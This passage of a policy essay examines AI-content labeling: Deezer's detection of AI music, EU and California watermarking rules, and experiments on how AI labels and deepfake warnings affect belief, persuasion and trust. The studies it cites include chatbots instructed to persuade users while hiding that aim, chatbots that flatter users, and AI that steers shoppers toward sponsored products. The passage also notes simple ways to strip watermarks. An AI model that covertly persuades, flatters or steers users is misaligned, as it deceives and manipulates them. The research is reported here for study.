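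This design removes the uploader's choice. Under Article 50 or an election law, the person who gains from hiding the use of AI has to disclose it. Deezer gains nothing from a flood of machine-made songs and loses money and goodwill to fraud, so it has a good reason to look for such songs. It also drops labeled tracks from its recommendations, so they lose much of their potential audience even if no listener reads the label. Deezer can impose this penalty within days, without a hearing or a court.

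The low listening figures do not prove that the policy works, since most of these tracks might have found no audience anyway. The detector also misses some AI music. Well-known AI artists, including Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue, had no AI label on Deezer, Spotify, Apple Music, Tidal or YouTube, according to a leaked report described in *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows* (Lee, 2026). Deezer's label is for fully AI-generated tracks, so a producer might escape it by adding a human voice or a real guitar. If so, the artists with the most listeners would have the strongest incentive to evade the label.

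Mistaking a human musician's work for AI-generated music could cost the musician their income, so a system like this needs a quick appeals process. *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, a 2026 study of social media platforms' policies, found only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when the platform mislabels human work as AI-generated.

### Who could take the place of the licensed station

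Online, a regulator faces millions of people, many of them anonymous or abroad, instead of a short list of license holders, and it often has no recording to check. The EU runs a public database of platforms' moderation decisions, but users can't pick out AI labels in it for the four platforms in the August study. The data that platforms officially supply to researchers also omit AI labels, so Rijsbosch and colleagues had to collect their data directly from the sites.

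The sanctions on individual users are weaker still. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found that when users fail to disclose AI content, most platforms just add the label themselves, and only a few do more. Someone who wants to deceive people therefore has little to lose by hiding the use of AI. On most platforms, the worst outcome is that the post gets labeled, perhaps after most of its viewers have already seen it. Even a $4,000 fine for failing to name a sponsor is a harsher penalty.

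Defenders of the new laws can reply that the laws do not need to reach millions of people. Most AI video comes from a modest number of companies, and most people see it on a handful of platforms. Regulators can find and fine these companies, so the companies could play the part that licensed stations once did. The chairs of the group that wrote the EU code's marking rules drew on California's law, and in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) they describe the two sets of rules as aligned. A company could therefore build one marking system for both markets.

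This reply is good but incomplete. The September test supports it, since nine of the ten tools marked their output and Instagram labeled most of what it received. But a station chose its programs and could ask the producer about them before broadcast, while a platform receives a file from a stranger and has to rely on what is in it. The AI company knows that its system made a video of a flood, but not whether the user will post it as a joke, a film scene or news. Neither the platform nor the AI company knows enough to attach a harm label, so they can provide only an origin label.

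People can also avoid the companies that comply. The EU's rules cover open-source systems too, but someone who runs a model on their own computer can often switch off the marking. California's rules for download sites will make generators that don't mark their output harder to find, though sites beyond the state's reach may keep offering them. Filming a screen with a phone also removes the metadata and, if the equipment is cheap, might damage a watermark.

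Liability is also unclear under EU law. If a user removes a sound watermark and the resulting deepfake spreads widely, Slaughter and May see no clear answer to whether the provider or the platform should be liable. British broadcasting law avoided this problem by holding the broadcaster responsible even for what a production company had failed to tell it, as happened to the BBC over Gaza. California comes closer to that approach by giving each company in the chain its own duty. Its platform rules may face a challenge under Section 230, the federal statute that invalidated one of its election laws, although displaying a file's own metadata is much less intrusive than blocking the file.

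None of these obstacles explains why platforms missed a third of the files whose marks were intact. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to read the marks and "simply need the will to prioritize it." From January 1, California will be able to fine platforms that don't check for them. Uploading the same 17 files again after that date would be an easy way to test whether Quinn is right.

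## What AI labels do to audiences in experiments

Researchers usually test the effects of AI labels in online surveys. They show the same article, image or video to randomly chosen groups, tell only some of the groups that AI made it, and compare the answers. The findings can look contradictory, partly because the researchers measured different things. Some asked whether people believed the content, some whether it changed their minds, and others whether they trusted the person who had used AI.

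### Belief in an article

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) had the best sample, 3,861 British adults from a panel that recruits people at random from postal addresses. In mid-2024, they all read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half, the article ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

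The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It lowered interest in learning more about basic income by about 3% of the range. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on general concern about misinformation.

Half of the sample had first read a short explanation of generative AI, which mentioned that news organizations were starting to use it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points less in this group, or roughly 0.08 points compared with 0.24 in the other half. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI seem more normal. In the group that read it, 53% said they had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure. If unfamiliarity caused most of the drop in perceived accuracy, the drop has probably shrunk since 2024.

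### Persuasion

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants were told that an expert AI model wrote it, that a human policy expert wrote it, or nothing about its author. The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The experiment would have clearly detected a label that halved the persuasive effect. Most participants shown the AI label had noticed it, since 94.6% of them believed it.

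In both surveys, an AI label did not change support for a policy. Unlike the British survey, the one by Gallegos and colleagues also found no significant difference in how accurate people thought the argument was. Their label described the AI as an expert, which may have offset any distrust. Their groups were also less than a third as large as those in the British survey, so their survey could more easily have missed a small effect.

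Some older findings conflict less than they seem to with those of Gallegos and colleagues. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 review, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI author instead of a human one. That experiment measured people's opinions of the arguments, while Gallegos and colleagues measured whether the arguments changed people's views. Someone can rate an argument poorly and still move toward its conclusion.

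Readers also have a fairly good reason to give an origin label little weight when they judge an argument, because a sound argument for paying student athletes, for example, is just as sound if a machine wrote it.

Learning what the writer is trying to do is more useful than learning that the writer is an AI. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies in the last week of July 2026. Its instructions were to persuade them with facts and to hide that goal. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw an "AI-generated" label in the EU's design before the chat and a banner throughout it. The third saw the same label with the chatbot's instructions quoted underneath.

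| Disclosure | Average shift toward the chatbot's side (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

People learned almost nothing from the AI label, because at least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to an AI. That includes the group without a label, 29.5% of whom falsely remembered seeing one. The instructions were new to people and made them more aware that someone had tried to persuade them. In the sponsorship meta-analysis, labels that mentioned persuasive intent also did better.

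This is one of the most encouraging results for disclosure. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which chatbots had been especially persuasive, and they can't tell which part of the disclosure worked. People who saw the instructions also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and wanted stronger penalties for it. A campaign would therefore have good reason to describe its instructions vaguely or inaccurately unless someone could check them.

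Frank warnings do not always work this well. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) concerns chatbots that flatter users and agree with them too readily. A plain AI disclosure did not detectably change how people perceived the chatbot. Warnings about the flattery lowered trust in it slightly, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and did little to stop people from following its advice. People may find it easier to disregard a warning about a general tendency than the exact instructions for the conversation they are about to have.

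Labels may also do little for shoppers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) measured which products 2,012 people chose when AI models steered them toward sponsored ones. The researchers then explained the manipulation and let people reconsider. Sales of sponsored products fell by 5 percentage points among people who had seen an explicit disclosure during their chats, virtually the same as among people who had seen none. If the disclosure had already put shoppers on their guard, the explanation should have changed fewer minds in that group.

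### Trust in the person who discloses

AI labels have a more consistent effect on the reputation of whoever used the AI. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports the experiments, which covered tasks from business communication to art and users including supervisors, subordinates and professors.

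Schilke and Reimann found the penalty whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and rewording the disclosure did not remove it. They attribute the penalty to legitimacy, meaning that people see using AI as a less proper way to do the job. This is consistent with the findings on persuasion, because a reader can accept an argument and still think less of the colleague who had AI write it.

The penalty was larger when a third party exposed the AI use than when users disclosed it themselves. Like candidates deciding whether to label a campaign ad, users must therefore choose between disclosing and accepting the smaller penalty, or staying silent and risking the larger one. If many people can safely ignore a disclosure law, it may mostly penalize those who disclose honestly.

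It is unclear how long the penalty for disclosing AI use will last. Schilke and Reimann found a smaller penalty among people who like technology and consider AI accurate, though it did not disappear. If such views spread, the penalty should shrink.

### Videos people know are fake

A filmed confession is evidence only if the person really made it, so viewers who learn that a confession is fake should ignore it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people, to test whether viewers do. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

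In the first two experiments, people watched what looked like secret footage of John Carter, an invented local official, admitting he had taken a bribe. In the third, an invented vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some people first read a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video." Others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or no warning at all. The first two experiments also each had a control group that saw the video with noise over the incriminating words. The researchers asked everyone whether the person was guilty, and why. The table shows the share who said yes and gave the video as their reason.

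| What people saw | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession hidden by noise | 12% | 10% | – |
| Deepfake, no warning | – | 86% | 88% |
| Deepfake, general warning | – | 63% | – |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Real video, no warning | – | 90% | 83% |
| Real video, specific (false) warning | – | 66% | 79% |

The specific warning clearly helped, but about half the people who read it still relied on the video. The second experiment allows a rough estimate of what was left. On a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), the average was −0.29 for the control group, 2.14 for the deepfake without a warning, and 0.62 with the specific warning. The share of the deepfake's effect that survived was therefore

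(0.62 + 0.29) / (2.14 + 0.29) ≈ 37%.

The video influenced even people who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, and their average guilt rating was exactly the same as that of all 75. Psychologists had already found this effect, called the continued influence effect, with written misinformation.

The main objection is that the scenario was fictional. Participants had to judge an invented man, John Carter, from an invented video that the researchers then described as fake within the story. Some may have treated the exercise like a film, in which a character's confession settles the matter. Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested it. The objection casts doubt on the 37% figure, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the whole effect.

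*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two later experiments with larger samples, each of 1,250 British adults. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was a deepfake, and its content therefore likely to be false, made people less inclined to blame him, but they still blamed him more than people who had seen no video. In the second experiment, some versions also introduced the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. That introduction and the warning together removed only about half of the video's effect.

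This warning was both a harm label and an origin label, so the problem isn't just that "deepfake" is too neutral a word. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people wanted to know who had driven the car, and the warning ruled out one suspect without naming another. If so, a correction that explains what really happened might work better. Often, though, the event never happened, and a mayor falsely accused of taking a bribe can't name someone else who took it. The study also used invented people, and it isn't a fully independent check because Clark and Lewandowsky were among its authors.

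*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Hameleers and colleagues in *Communication Research*, reports an experiment with deepfakes of real politicians. Petrova (2026) describes the experiment in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. The researchers ran it over about a week in 2021 with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathizing with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigrants.

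Most viewers were suspicious of the video, but they still thought less of the two politicians, especially if they had supported them. A point-by-point fact-check straight after the video further reduced belief in it but did not repair the politician's reputation. General tips on spotting fabricated news had almost no effect.

The fact-check seems to have worked less well than Clark and Lewandowsky's warning, but the two results measure different things. The warning came before the video and concerned a factual question, whether Carter was guilty. The fact-check came afterward, and the damage was to how viewers felt about the speaker. They already doubted the speech, so confirming their doubts could not easily change that feeling.

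The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, which is reassuring except in the last few days of a campaign. Petrova also reports that seeing the video twice made the damage worse among Americans, and many viewers would see a successful deepfake more than twice.

### Warnings on genuine videos

A false warning can protect a guilty person. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, such a warning reduced the share of participants who relied on Carter's real confession from 90% to 66%. The general reminder about deepfakes lowered guilt ratings for both the real and the fake confession. For the fake one, it lowered them almost as much as the specific warning did, but it did not make people more likely to think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general reminders because they encourage doubt about all videos.

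Doubts like these can persist. Hameleers and Marquart showed people an authentic video message and an accusation that it was misinformation or disinformation. The accusation made the video less credible to them, and the effect remained when 788 people answered again three days later. Their views on the policy in the video did not change, which fits the surveys on AI labels and persuasion.

### What labels do to everything else

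Most of these experiments used a single article, conversation or video, so they could not show how labels affect nearby unlabeled content. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) showed 24 social media posts each to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Twelve posts had human-made images and 12 had realistic AI images. Half of each set made true claims and the rest made false ones. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third group saw labels of which one in three was wrong.

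As intended, the labels helped people reject false claims with AI images, raising the share correctly rejected from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people also became more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and less likely to believe true claims with AI images. The coefficients of the researchers' statistical model imply that accuracy fell by roughly three percentage points on the former and five on the latter. Accuracy on true claims with human-made images did not clearly change.

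The researchers had told people that the labels marked images AI might have made, but people still seem to have used them as a shortcut to decide what was true. Overall, the groups that saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, although the difference was barely statistically significant.

The extra belief in false claims with human-made images looks like the implied truth effect, but the labels may instead have drawn people's attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as a real photograph with a false caption. Altay and Gilardi found no such increase in belief when they labeled news headlines. The results conflict, since both teams measured belief in unlabeled items, though images may work differently from text.

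A small side effect can matter because platforms leave so much unlabeled. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform carries 1,000 false posts, 200 with AI images and 800 with genuine photographs. Without labels, a reader believes 30% of them. Labeling the AI images cuts belief in those posts to 15%, but seeing the labels raises belief in the unlabeled false posts to 32%.

| | No labels | Half of AI images labeled | All AI images labeled |
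|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled posts believed | – | 15 of 100 | 30 of 200 |
| Unlabeled posts believed | 300 of 1,000 | 288 of 900 | 256 of 800 |
| **Total believed** | **300** | **303** | **286** |

Labeling every AI image helps, but labeling half of them leaves the reader slightly worse off than labeling none. Each label prevents 0.15 errors, and each unlabeled post adds 0.02. The platform breaks even when

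0.15 × labeled posts = 0.02 × (1,000 − labeled posts),

which gives about 118 labeled posts, or 59% of the AI images. Platforms labeled only about a third of the deepfakes in one sample of real posts. Labeling more posts might also strengthen the implied truth effect, and the break-even point would then be higher.

The example leaves out true posts, which could reverse the result. If the platform also carried 5,000 true posts with genuine photographs, and the labels led readers to believe another 2% of them, readers would make 100 fewer mistakes. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found no such gain, but a real platform carries far more true posts than false ones, so a gain too small for them to detect could still matter.

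People rely on these labels without trusting them much. In the group where every label was correct, 67.3% said they had noticed unlabeled AI images, although there were none. About three-quarters of the people who saw labels still wanted them on real platforms.

Viewers also have little chance of catching a wrong label. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026), 30 people looked at real and AI-generated faces, some with false labels, while researchers recorded their brain activity and eye movements. Brain responses did not clearly differ between real and AI-generated faces. False labels produced a stronger response of a type that researchers associate with reassessing what one sees. The sample is small, and brain responses do not show what people believed, but the results suggest that labels can affect how people process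 a face as well as what they later say about it.

### The wording of the label

Wittenberg and colleagues compared origin labels with harm labels. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) reports that both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. Origin labels alone had little effect on whether people said they would engage with a post, while harm labels and combined labels were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

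Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that every image in that experiment was both AI-generated and misleading. So a reader who took "AI-generated" to mean "false" was always right. The experiment is good evidence about labels on deceptive AI images, but it could not measure the harm that the same assumption does to true posts.

A label's wording also affects what people infer from it. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues' summary of research by Epstein and colleagues, participants understood "AI Generated" to describe how content was made, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that it was intended to mislead. A regulator who wants a neutral label for the content's origin should avoid the last two terms.

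Even a neutral label may exaggerate how much AI did. Altay and Gilardi found that people distrusted headlines labeled as AI-generated because they assumed AI had done all the work. LeeYouk's system is meant to fix this by letting creators credit AI for particular tasks, explain why they used it, and mark the parts of an image it changed. Fifteen creators and 15 viewers tried it with posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Creators said it let them explain their decisions precisely, and viewers said they became more aware of partial edits.

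Viewers who approved of a disclosure did not always trust the image. That seems reasonable, because an honest account of how someone generated a picture of an air strike doesn't make the picture evidence that the strike happened. The study tested a design with only 30 people, so it can't show how a large audience would respond.

LeeYouk describes another study in which detailed notes about AI use in news made readers check sources more often but lowered their trust and their subscriptions. The same readers had said they preferred detailed notes. A newspaper that tracks its subscriptions would probably notice the drop and shorten the notes.

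### From the survey to the feed

Nearly all of these researchers made the label hard to miss. Spearing and colleagues kept their warning on screen for at least five seconds before the video. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept a banner in view throughout the chat, and 97.8% of the participants who saw the AI label remembered it. On a phone, a small label competes with the next post for attention, so its benefits are probably weaker. The side effects are probably weaker too, because people who never notice labels can't conclude anything from a missing one.

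Most participants also saw labels in only one short session. People who see a label repeatedly might learn what it means, or stop noticing it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that even their successful disclosure could become somewhat less effective as users get used to it.

There is even less evidence on behavior, because most of these studies recorded ratings or intentions. The posts in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey had no buttons for liking or sharing. An earlier comparison of ten label designs, by Gamage and colleagues, found no effect on engagement, but Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which engagement with AI-labeled content declined. Whether these findings conflict is unclear, because saying that one would share a post is different from sharing it. If labels do reduce engagement, creators would have another reason to avoid them.

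Field trials could settle some of this, but outside researchers can't easily run them. As *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains, they can use only the tools any user has, such as posting, replying and buying advertisements, and they have little control over who sees the result. They can't label half of the AI videos in a feed and compare them with the rest.

Platforms could test how AI labels affect what people share. California's rules for large platforms may soon make it illegal to withhold AI labels from a control group there, but a platform could still randomly vary a label's wording, size or position. It could then compare how often people share the labeled posts and, to test for the implied truth effect, how often they share false posts without labels.
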